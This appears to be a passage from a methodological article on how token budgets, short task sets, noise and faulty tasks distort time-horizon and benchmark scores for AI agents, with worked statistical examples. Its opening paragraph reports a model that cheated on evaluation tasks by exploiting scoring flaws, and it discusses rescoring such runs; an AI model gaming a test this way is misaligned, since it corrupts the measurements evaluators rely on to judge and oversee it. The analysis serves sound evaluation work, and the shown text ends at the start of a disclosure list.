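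Cheating makes this dependence worse. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tasks. METR's reviewers normally look for runs that exploit a flaw in the scoring and rescore them where necessary. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating in three and failing three. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the evaluator removes those runs. The 50% time horizon could therefore be shorter or longer than these tasks. A run with cheating is much like a censored run, because nobody knows whether the model would have solved the task honestly.

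### AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens

AISI ran out of hard tasks in cyber security too. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% time horizons on a set with only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million total tokens per attempt partly to make results comparable over time and partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. It acknowledges that results under this limit understate what the models can do.

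It is reasonable to keep a limit constant so that results stay comparable, but part of a newer model's gain may then come from using fewer tokens on the same tasks.

The argument about measurability is weaker. The limit does create failures to fit the curve to, but some of them only mean that the model did not finish within 2.5 million tokens. The fitted number is then the length of task the model can complete on that budget, and quoting it without the budget changes the claim. AISI includes the budget when it states a result in full. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

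With the budget limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the limit caused all of its failures on the longest tasks.

Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so even a limit of 2.5 million tokens was too high to produce the failures needed for the fit. These six tasks are clear exceptions to the rough relation between tokens and human time used earlier, which implied that the longest task a model could finish on this budget would take a human about 1.3 hours. AISI reports large upper error bars for both models and says that its tasks are too short to show how quickly the models' reliability would decline.

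AISI could lower the limit to make the newest models fail again, but their results would then not be comparable with those of older models, which was the first reason for keeping the limit constant. It would also have to lower the limit again for every new generation. A token limit can postpone the need for longer tasks, but the benchmark then measures something narrower than ability.

### How the two ceilings distort the result

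A token limit and a lack of long tasks affect a time horizon differently. Suppose a model's success rate follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. The table gives invented success rates for this model under four conditions, and the time horizon from a logistic fit to each column.

| Human time for the task | Tasks up to 32 hours, no token limit | Tasks up to 32 hours, token limit | Tasks up to 8 hours, no token limit | The same, with a lucky result at 8 hours |
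|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 40% | 67% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 10% | – | – |
| 32 hours | 33% | 0% | – | – |
| **Fitted 50% time horizon** | 16 hours | 5.8 hours | 16 hours | 30 hours |
| **Fitted 80% time horizon** | 4 hours | 2.9 hours | 4 hours | 4.9 hours |

The token limit eliminates successes mainly on the longest tasks, so the curve becomes steeper and the 50% time horizon falls by almost two thirds, to 5.8 hours. This estimate looks precise because the set contains many failures and the curve crosses 50% well within the range of task lengths. More tasks or runs under the same limit would only confirm it. The 80% time horizon changes much less because it depends on shorter tasks, which the limit rarely interrupts.

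Without tasks longer than 8 hours, the fit gives the right 50% time horizon as long as the success rates are exact and the curve keeps its shape beyond 8 hours. In practice, the rates are never exact. If the model happens to do 8 percentage points better on the 8-hour tasks, the estimate rises to 30 hours, and if it does 8 points worse, the estimate drops to about 11. With tasks up to 32 hours, the same variation on the 8-hour tasks would move the estimate only between about 15 and 17 hours.

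A wide confidence interval is a sign that the tasks are too short. Adding a token limit to narrow the interval removes that sign, and the new estimate, though more certain, measures only what the model can do within the limit.

### Time horizons at larger budgets

AISI later fitted time horizons at several token budgets and found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% time horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. At the frontier, the time horizon increased from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

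The first of these results is easier to trust because both estimates lie within the range of the tasks. The 14-hour estimate exceeds the longest task by two hours, so it relies on the curve keeping its shape where AISI has no data. Once AISI relaxed the token limit, the main obstacle was that the tasks were too short.

The 2-hour figure can be consistent with a model solving every task above eight hours on the same budget. A model that fails some of the shorter tasks gets a shallow curve, which can fall below 80% early even if the model does very well on six long tasks. The figure may also describe the trend across models more than any single model.

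AISI found a roughly 60% steeper trend with the larger budget, but that figure applies only to the two fits it compared. It can't be used to adjust AISI's better-known estimate that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, because that estimate covers models since late 2024 and predates the newest ones. AISI also recalculated the 4.7 months leaving out one model at a time, and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The choice of budget appears to matter more than which models are included, although the two checks cover different periods.

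Lyptus Research, a company that works on AI safety, found a similar effect with its own tasks. It applied METR's method to 291 offensive cyber tasks, with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

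This increase probably overstates the effect of the budget. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. Those tasks got a second chance, while the tasks it had solved, some perhaps by luck, kept their successes. If p₁ is the chance of success with 2 million tokens and p₂ the chance with 10 million, and each task gets one attempt and at most one re-run, the expected score after re-running the failures is

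p₁ + (1 − p₁) · p₂.

Suppose the larger budget makes no difference, so that p₂ equals p₁, and attempts are fully independent. On tasks where the model has a 50% chance of success, the measured score would rise to 75%. This alone would make the 50% time horizon 2.4 times as long with a slope of 1 and 4.3 times as long with a slope of 0.6. The reported increase is 3.4-fold.

Attempts at the same task are not independent, however, which makes the bias smaller. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt therefore helps only on the mixed third. If the model succeeds half the time on those tasks, re-running the failures raises the score from 50% to about 58% and makes the time horizon about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long, assuming the slope stays the same. By this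 estimate, much of the 3.4-fold increase would be a real effect of the budget, but the estimate depends on the slope and on how consistent GPT-5.3 Codex is on these tasks.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by also re-running the failed tasks at the original limit and comparing the two sets of re-runs. A cleaner method is to give every task the larger budget from the start and calculate the scores at lower limits from the same runs, as AISI does in its fit to token-censored success rates.

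The Decoder reports that Lyptus sees the jump as a sign that it is still underestimating the rate of progress. That conclusion requires results from more than one model. If older models gained as much from 10 million tokens, all the time horizons would be longer but the rate of progress would be the same.

### Building longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) explained that it needs them because most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Removing tasks that every model solves, as Terminal-Bench 4.0 did, saves money but doesn't raise the highest level of capability the benchmark can measure.

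Adding longer tasks can reduce the uncertainty in an estimate. METR's January 2026 revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The revision also changed results that nobody had thought too uncertain. The 50% time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in individual time horizons mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and less to new evaluation software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would also shift the trend. Evaluators who add long tasks therefore have to test older models on the new set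 too, or the trend line will mix progress with the change of tasks.

In a long task, later work depends on earlier work, as when each repair to a complex system reveals a new fault. An evaluator therefore can't make a long task by joining short ones. METR points out that 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. Tasks with dependent steps take longer to design and check.

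Long tasks are also expensive to time. Testing the 80% level requires 14 tasks. If each takes 40 hours and three people complete all of them, that is 1,680 hours of work, or $168,000 at $100 an hour. People who give up after 30 hours also need to be paid. Understandably, METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others.

These estimates are rough. By METR's analysis, 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. Estimates for the longest tasks also tend to be too high. A task listed at 24 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 12-hour task than an underestimated 48-hour one, because the set has more tasks of around 12 hours. METR expects this to make the best models' time horizons too long. Using one rough method, METR estimated that they should be about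 30% lower, but it could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%. When it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent 50% time horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks are not the main reason for the high values.

Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which leaves out those who worked for a long time and failed. Excluding these censored attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failed attempts and found time horizons 28 to 47% longer. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. Doubling times could change more if METR had used more skilled people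 for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

Equal proportional increases in task length may not bring equal increases in difficulty, even when the lengths are measured perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve, using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A similar flat stretch could exist among tasks of 40 or 100 hours, and an evaluator would find it only by including tasks of several lengths in that range. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic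 plots with time horizons, particularly when evaluators add longer tasks to a benchmark.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour time horizon would have been longer than every task in the previous set. The lengths of the new tasks are also estimates, so the one-week figure is probably less exact than it sounds.

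METR also added tasks that call for judgement, which models fail for reasons other than length. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these leave models room to improve without taking weeks to complete, but people have to grade at least some of the results, which is slower than running tests and harder to repeat exactly.

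Data from real work suggest that length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed on their own 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A logistic curve through these two points, each placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, far short of a working week. Completion rates also varied with the kind of work, from 25% for writing certain software to 79% for monitoring training runs. METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, while research inside a company often depends on unwritten knowledge. Adding longer tasks of the same kind would let METR measure longer time horizons but would not remove this difference.

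### Partial credit and continuous scores

Partial credit makes better use of the long tasks an evaluator already has. None of the first seven models finished AISI's simulated 32-step attack, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given them all zero. By counting steps, AISI could still tell the weaker models from the stronger ones and see progress long before the first success. Later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

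However, some steps take longer than others. If the first 16 steps take an expert three hours and the other 16 take 17 hours, a model that completes only the first 16 has done half of the steps but only 15% of the work. Evaluators can reduce this problem by weighting each step by how long it takes a human, but then they need to time every step.

An agent that gets stuck at step 10 never attempts steps 11 to 32. Those steps count as failures, although the agent might have managed some of them. To find out, the evaluator can start extra runs from a later point with the earlier steps already done. This uses more tokens and requires a saved copy of the environment for each starting point.

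Partial credit also depends on the designer's idea of how to do the task. An agent that takes a shortcut may lose points for the steps it skips, and one that has information about the scoring may collect easy points without getting closer to the goal. Partial success also has little value for some purposes. For example, a buyer who needs working software can't use a program that does half of what it should. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of complete successes next to the partial score.

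A continuous score goes further because it doesn't set a point at which the task is complete. If the task is to make a program as fast as possible, a better agent can usually still improve on the best result so far. METR's time-horizon analysis converts every result to a pass or a fail, including the continuous scores from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 already passes nearly every attempt at four of the RE-Bench tasks, so a stronger model could barely improve on its pass rate. Scoring the quality of each solution could still distinguish the two models without adding new tasks.

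A given improvement is hard to interpret. Making a program 10% faster may take an afternoon if no one has worked on it before and months if experts have already optimised it. To make sense of a continuous score, evaluators therefore need human results at several levels of quality, as in METR's expenditure horizon, which compares what people and AI systems spend to achieve the same improvement. Small gains can also be noise, so evaluators have to measure each solution repeatedly. Many kinds of work have no natural continuous scale. A proof is either valid or not, so an evaluator who wants to measure longer proofs still has to find harder theorems.

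## Checking whether a limit changed the score

After a test, the evaluator has to find out whether any of its limits affected the score. The evaluator can partly answer this from the run logs, without running the test again, by counting how many runs ended for each reason and measuring how fast the score was still rising at the limit. If either result suggests that a limit affected the score, the next steps are to repeat the test with a higher limit and to rule out noise and faulty tasks.

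### Counting why runs ended

In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a run ended when it used up its tokens or when the model kept repeating an answer. In the feedback condition, a run also ended at the first correct answer. The table shows how many runs used up their tokens.

| Benchmark | Token limit | Used up, without feedback | Used up, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 34.5% | 13.2% |
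| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Without feedback, a run continues even after a correct answer, so some of the 34.5% of Terminal-Bench runs that used up their tokens may already have succeeded. With feedback, every run that used up its tokens ended without a correct answer, so the last column shows the most points by which the token limit could have lowered each benchmark's score.

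If almost no runs reach the token limit, that limit can't have affected the score much, but another rule may have. On HealthBench, at least 99.5% of runs ended because of repeated answers. After three or more submissions in a row, the scaffold uses a separate language model to check whether they all mean the same thing, and ends the run if they do. McFadyen and colleagues warn that this rule may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others. The evaluator therefore needs a separate count for every way a run can end.

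Even when many runs reach a limit, the limit may not have affected the score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a system identified only as Model E regularly reached its token limit on Cybench, a set of security challenges. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made a negligible difference to its success rate. The evaluators suggest that the model may have been using its tokens without getting closer to a solution.

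### Measuring the slope at the limit

To tell whether the last tokens were still producing successes, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit B with the score at half the limit:

g = (S(B) − S(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

The result g is the slope of the score curve, in percentage points per tenfold increase in the budget. If a model scores 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, the slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if the slope is below 1.

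By this test, scores on most of their benchmarks were still rising for at least some models. The middle column below shows a cruder measure, calculated from the average gains between the usual and raised budgets.

| Benchmark | Average slope above the usual budget, in points per tenfold | Models still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | Mixed; the two oldest models levelled off earliest |
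| Terminal-Bench | 9.2 | All six |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3 | One of six without feedback, two of six with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.0 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in both conditions, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in one each |
| HealthBench | 0.1 | None |
| AISI cyber tasks | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | – | Three of five |

The slope is more useful than the gain because the gain depends on how much the budget rose. On Terminal-Bench, the budget rose by little more than a third, so a gain of only 1.3 points does not necessarily mean the score had levelled off. At the same rate per proportional increase in budget, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points.

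A curve can also flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, had both levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

The slope of the curve is most informative when combined with the number of runs the limit stopped. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving on SWE-Bench Pro at the limit, but with feedback only about 9 of the 3,000 runs by all six models used up their tokens. Almost no runs were therefore left that could raise the curves further, however steep they were. McFadyen and colleagues also expect these curves to flatten soon, judging by their shape. On HealthBench, the curve had to be flat near 10 million tokens because almost no runs lasted that long, so the plateau depends on both the model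 and the stopping rule.

The slope can't show the effect of resources above the limit that applied during the runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, used finished runs to calculate how much of each model's Cybench score came from spending above $0.80 per task. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that spending added almost nothing. The study warns against concluding that the model can't use a larger budget, because the model's runs had a low limit from the start and so included little spending above $0.80.

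### How few successes a "flat" result depends on

A slope of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget is 0.3 points per doubling, or 1.5 successes in 500 runs (100 tasks with five runs each). A model therefore counts as still rising if two of its runs succeed in the second half of the budget, but as flat if only one does.

Chance alone can easily produce either result. If the true slope is 2 points, the evaluator should expect about three late successes in 500 runs. But about 20% of the time, the evaluator will see one or none and wrongly report a plateau. The real error rate is probably higher, since runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. AISI says the curves and plateaus in its own cyber results could shift with larger samples.

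The test is weakest on FrontierMath, where each condition has 60 runs (five on each of 12 problems). One late success there gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase, so the curve counts as flat only if there are no late successes. Even then, the true rate of late successes could be as high as 4.9% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), and the true slope could be about 16 points, which is steeper than the average slope on any benchmark in the table.

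An evaluator should therefore publish the number of late successes and the number of runs with the slope. It also helps to measure the slope over a wider range, such as from one tenth of the limit to the limit. A true slope of 2 points would then produce about ten successes in 500 runs instead of three. However, a curve that rose early in that range and then levelled off will still appear to be rising.

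### Repeating the test with more headroom

If many unsolved runs reached the limit, or the curve was still rising, an evaluator can check directly by raising the limit and testing again. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the same OpenAI model, switching from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when the researchers raised the budget for each task, so they attribute it to the time limit rather than to what the agents could do.

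The new limit has to be well above the old one. If the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in the budget, doubling the budget adds only 3 points, which can be hard to distinguish from the noise between two tests. Multiplying the budget by five adds 7 points.

The repeat run should include every task, as in Anthropic's memory calibration. Re-running only the failed tasks would introduce the same bias as in the Lyptus experiment on cyber time horizons.

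According to *Beyond Success Rate*, a comparison is most credible when both scores come from the same finished runs. If the evaluator calculates the score at the old limit from the runs at the new limit, random differences between runs can't affect the comparison. A few fresh runs at the old limit are still worthwhile if the agent can see its budget.

Resuming the stopped runs is another option, and it takes less compute. If the evaluator has saved the conversation and the state of the container, each run can continue from where the limit stopped it. The agent keeps its earlier mistakes as well as its progress, so it doesn't get a fresh attempt. In a set of 500 runs where 13.2% reached the limit, only 66 would have to continue.

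### Ruling out noise

Scores change between tests even when every setting stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). The benchmark has 500 tasks, so this took 60,000 task attempts. Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

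Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't stop scores from varying between runs. The model Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. Small rounding differences remain, for instance because servers process requests in batches of varying size. Two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent may then follow a completely different strategy.

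An evaluator who raises a limit and sees the score rise by 3 points may therefore be looking at noise. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between repeated tests, the number of tests needed at each limit to detect a true difference of d points is about

n = 15.7 · σ² / d².

Several of the twelve combinations had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that much variation, it would take four full tests at each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would take 36 to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference. With 100 tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would be more than twice as large, and the 3-point difference would need about 20 tests at each limit.

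The models in this study were fairly weak by current standards, and neither scaffold used compaction. Scores vary less by chance when a model solves nearly every task, while the summaries produced by compaction may add another source of variation. Evaluators should measure the noise in their own set-up before they rely on these figures.

### Ruling out faulty tasks

A faulty task can make it look as if the agent needed a larger budget. If a test rejects correct work, the agent may keep looking for a mistake that isn't there until it reaches the limit. The log then shows an unsolved run that ran out of tokens, even though no budget would have been enough.

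Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some instructions were too specific, some tests were too loose, and some environments had changed because they depended on outside software. After they released repairs as version 2.1, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents. The agents' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. In failed attempts at the repaired tasks, agents had used 28.8% of their tokens on work that counts as solvable in the new version.

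Repairing faulty tasks can therefore raise a score as much as a larger budget does, so it is best to check the tasks before changing the limit. This means confirming that each reference solution still passes in the current environment and reading a sample of the runs that reached the limit, starting with tasks that no model has solved at any budget.

### Correcting for runs that ended early

Some runs end before the limit because a server fails or the system kills a container. These runs are censored too, and the standard way to account for them is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958.

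Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 1, 2 and 4 million tokens. The system kills two others, at 1.5 and 3 million. The remaining five reach the limit unsolved. At each success, the method divides by the number of runs that were still going:

| Tokens | What happens | Runs still going just before | Estimated share unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | One success | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
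| 1.5 million | One run killed | 9 | 90% |
| 2 million | One success | 8 | 90% × 7/8 = 78.8% |
| 3 million | One run killed | 7 | 78.8% |
| 4 million | One success | 6 | 78.8% × 5/6 = 65.6% |
| 10 million | Five runs stopped | 5 | 65.6% |

The estimated success rate at 10 million tokens is 100% − 65.6%, or 34.4%. The plain rate is 30%, and deleting the two killed runs would give 37.5%. In general, if dᵢ runs succeed at tᵢ tokens and nᵢ were still going just before, the estimate is

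F(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all tᵢ ≤ t.

In effect, the method gives each killed run the chance of success that the surviving runs had from that point on, which is 27% for the run killed at 1.5 million tokens and 17% for the one killed at 3 million. Adding these to the three real successes gives 3.44 out of 10. With so few runs, the standard error is about 16 points, far more than the correction. The method is therefore worth using only on larger tests.

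The correction assumes that the killed runs were as likely to succeed as the others. This is reasonable when a power cut stops runs at random, but doubtful when the system kills a run for using too much memory, because the agent's strategy or the task may have caused the overuse. The 34.4% figure is too high if the killed runs were going to fail anyway, as might happen when an agent loads a huge file by mistake, and too low if they were close to success, as might happen when an agent is running a large final test. Anthropic found that most runs that crashed under its strictest memory setting would have failed anyway, which suggests that the correction would overstate the score there.

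When the cause of the kills is unclear, reporting the range of possible success rates is safer. Here the range is 30% to 50%, depending on how many of the two killed runs would have succeeded. Hard tasks may also account for most of the kills, so the evaluator should make the estimate for each task, or for groups of similar tasks, before averaging.

Runs in which the agent submits a wrong final answer are different because their outcome is known, so they have to stay in the calculation as unsolved up to the limit. If the two runs in the example had ended with wrong answers, the correct rate would be 30%.

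### Why the data stop at a shared limit

The Kaplan–Meier estimate ends at 10 million tokens because no run continued past that point. The five stopped runs might all have succeeded at 11 million tokens, or they might never have succeeded. The records would be the same in both cases, so no statistical method can distinguish them.

The same is true of whole models. In the ten-task example from earlier, the newer model and the equally expensive older one have identical score curves up to 10 million tokens. A straight line drawn through either curve on a logarithmic scale predicts about nine successes at 100 million tokens. That prediction is correct for the newer model, but the older one never solves more than six tasks.

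A forecast beyond the limit therefore has to rely on an assumption, usually about the shape of the curve. The evaluator can test this assumption only by giving some runs a higher limit.

### Fitting a curve to the average

The most impressive evidence for a regular shape comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark by ByteDance's research group Seed. It has 134 long tasks in fields such as software, science and formal mathematics, on which agents can keep improving their work for at least 12 hours. The researchers tested five models three times on each task and recorded the best score so far at every moment. On single tasks, the curves were irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all tasks, they followed a smooth S-shape that the researchers call log-sigmoid:

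S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is the working time, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β determines how steeply it rises. The average fit had an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect.

The researchers derive the shape from a model in which each part of a task that the agent has completed makes other parts easier to complete. In the simplest version, progress is proportional to the completed share x and to the remaining share 1 − x:

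dx/du = β · x · (1 − x), with u = ln(t / t_mid).

The solution is the log-sigmoid curve. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again at the end because little is left to do.

To test whether the formula can forecast, the researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 of 12 hours and predicted the rest. The typical error was below 1 point on a 100-point scale for all five models. This is useful, but the forecast extends to less than twice the fitted time. The formula also fitted tests of 28 and 72 hours, but fitting a complete curve is easier than predicting its end. The 72-hour test also covered only 18 tasks and two models.

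Several other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well. The log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, compared with 0.404 for a Weibull curve. Even a straight line on a logarithmic time scale had an error of only 0.717. These differences have little effect within the 12 hours, but they matter a great deal when the curves are extended further. The two invented curves below differ by less than 0.3 points between half an hour and 12 hours.

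| Working time | Log-sigmoid curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 2 hours | 21.9 | 21.7 |
| 4 hours | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 8 hours | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| 12 hours | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 48 hours | 52.8 | 48.3 |
| 120 hours | 56.3 | 48.5 |
| No limit | 60.0 | 48.5 |

An evaluator with 12 hours of data could not tell which of these curves is correct, yet the model's final score is 60 on one and 48.5 on the other. A fitted S_max is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the plateau.

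### Fitting a curve to each task

The shape of an average curve also depends on the mix of tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at mathematics problems, proofs and attacks on chatbots' safeguards. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems follows a power law, which changes much more slowly, because the easy problems are soon solved and the hard ones remain. An evaluator who extends the average curve is therefore guessing about the tasks that no run has solved yet.

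Jorgensen and colleagues avoid this by modelling each task separately. They explain the steepness of the single-task curves with a random walk, a process that moves by a partly random amount at each step. If the average step is towards the goal, most walks reach it after a similar number of steps.

The method can save a lot of computation. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of 26.75 billion. Jorgensen and colleagues found that fits to 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive generations of models. Those runs would use at most 20 million tokens if there were 20 in total, or 2.1 billion if there were 20 for each task, which is still about a twelfth of the full evaluation's maximum.

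But the fits did not make it easy to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, perhaps because the task curves are so steep. Suppose successful runs on a task typically take 10 million tokens, and about two thirds of them fall within a factor of 1.6 of that number. If the spread is normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success within 1 million tokens is less than one in a million. Twenty runs of 1 million tokens would almost certainly all fail, so their results would look the same as those from an impossible task.

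Short runs would reveal much more if success were equally likely at every moment. If the task still typically took 10 million tokens, each run of 1 million would have a 6.7% chance of success, and 20 of them would have a 75% chance of at least one success. Because runs actually vary little, a task's curve is easy to predict once some runs have succeeded, but there is usually no warning before the first success.

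Short runs can still distinguish newer models from older ones, presumably because newer models do better or work faster on the easier tasks. These runs can show that a model has improved, but not how much it could do with 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing the budget of individual runs.

### What one run per task cannot show

Time horizons can also be used to extrapolate whether an agent that gets through ten hours of a task without a fatal mistake is likely to get through the next ten. The answer depends on the hazard, which is the risk of failing at the next moment, given that the agent has not failed so far. Ord first suggested that this risk is constant, then concluded from later fits that it declines as a task goes on. If it does decline, agents would complete very long tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict.

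Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data can't support this conclusion, because a time-horizon curve compares different tasks of different lengths. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are riskier than others. The agent's successes on long tasks then come mainly from the safer ones, so the average curve looks as if the hazard declines, although it is constant within each task. For the slopes that METR typically finds, falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce the same curve, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

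Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks differ. In Zhao's model, at a task length where the agent succeeds in 50% of runs and the curve has a slope of 0.8, two runs of the same task both succeed 33% of the time if the hazard falls as steeply as the curve suggests, 36% if it is constant and 43% in one case where it rises. In METR's data, all the runs of a model on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent, according to an analysis by Fithian and a co-author that Zhao cites.

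When Zhao applied the method to METR's original set of tasks, the results for five leading models suggested a rising hazard. On the newer set, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also lists assumptions that can't be checked with these data, including that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one and that runs are independent. Runs may not be independent if the evaluator starts them together on the same servers. Running them in separate batches reduces this problem, but finding out how the hazard changes within a task requires testing the same task at several lengths.

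### How far extrapolation can replace expensive runs

An evaluator can extrapolate from short runs to check whether a new model is better than the last one, or to decide where a larger budget is most likely to matter. It also seems reasonable to forecast the average score over a hundred or more varied tasks at up to twice the tested budget, as *EdgeBench* did for time. The evidence doesn't support forecasts at ten times the budget, estimates of the final plateau or predictions about particular unsolved tasks. Safety decisions often depend on such tasks, so they require real runs at the budget in question.

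The evaluator doesn't have to extend every run, however. Suppose 300 of 500 runs succeed within 10 million tokens and 200 reach the limit unsolved. The evaluator picks 40 of the 200 at random and resumes them with a new limit of 50 million. If 10 of the 40 succeed, about 25% of all the stopped runs would probably have done so, and the estimated score at 50 million tokens is

60% + 40% × 25% = 70%.

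The standard error from choosing only 40 runs is about 2.7 points. Resuming them takes up to 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 8 billion for all 200. At $0.20 per million tokens, the price used earlier, that is $320 instead of $1,600. The evaluator has to choose the runs at random, because picking the most promising ones will overestimate the score.

A sample of 40 runs is too small to reliably find rare successes. If only 2% of the stopped runs would succeed by 50 million tokens, there is a 45% chance that none of the 40 will. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 150 runs if the stopped runs are a sample from a much larger number, so the evaluator might as well resume all 200.

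## Reporting scores and how they scale

A score of 60% can mean that a model failed 40% of the tasks or that the evaluator stopped 40% of the runs too early. Readers can tell the difference only if the evaluator publishes more than the score. Chlebus, in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, says that developers publish hundreds of scores but rarely share the prompts, scaffolds and settings behind them. The talk promotes a tool for running benchmarks, so Chlebus has an interest in making this complaint. But Chlebus fairly asks whether the model could make 10, 50 or unlimited tool calls per task, and how many answers reached the length limit.

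### What to disclose

An evaluator should publish the following with every score:

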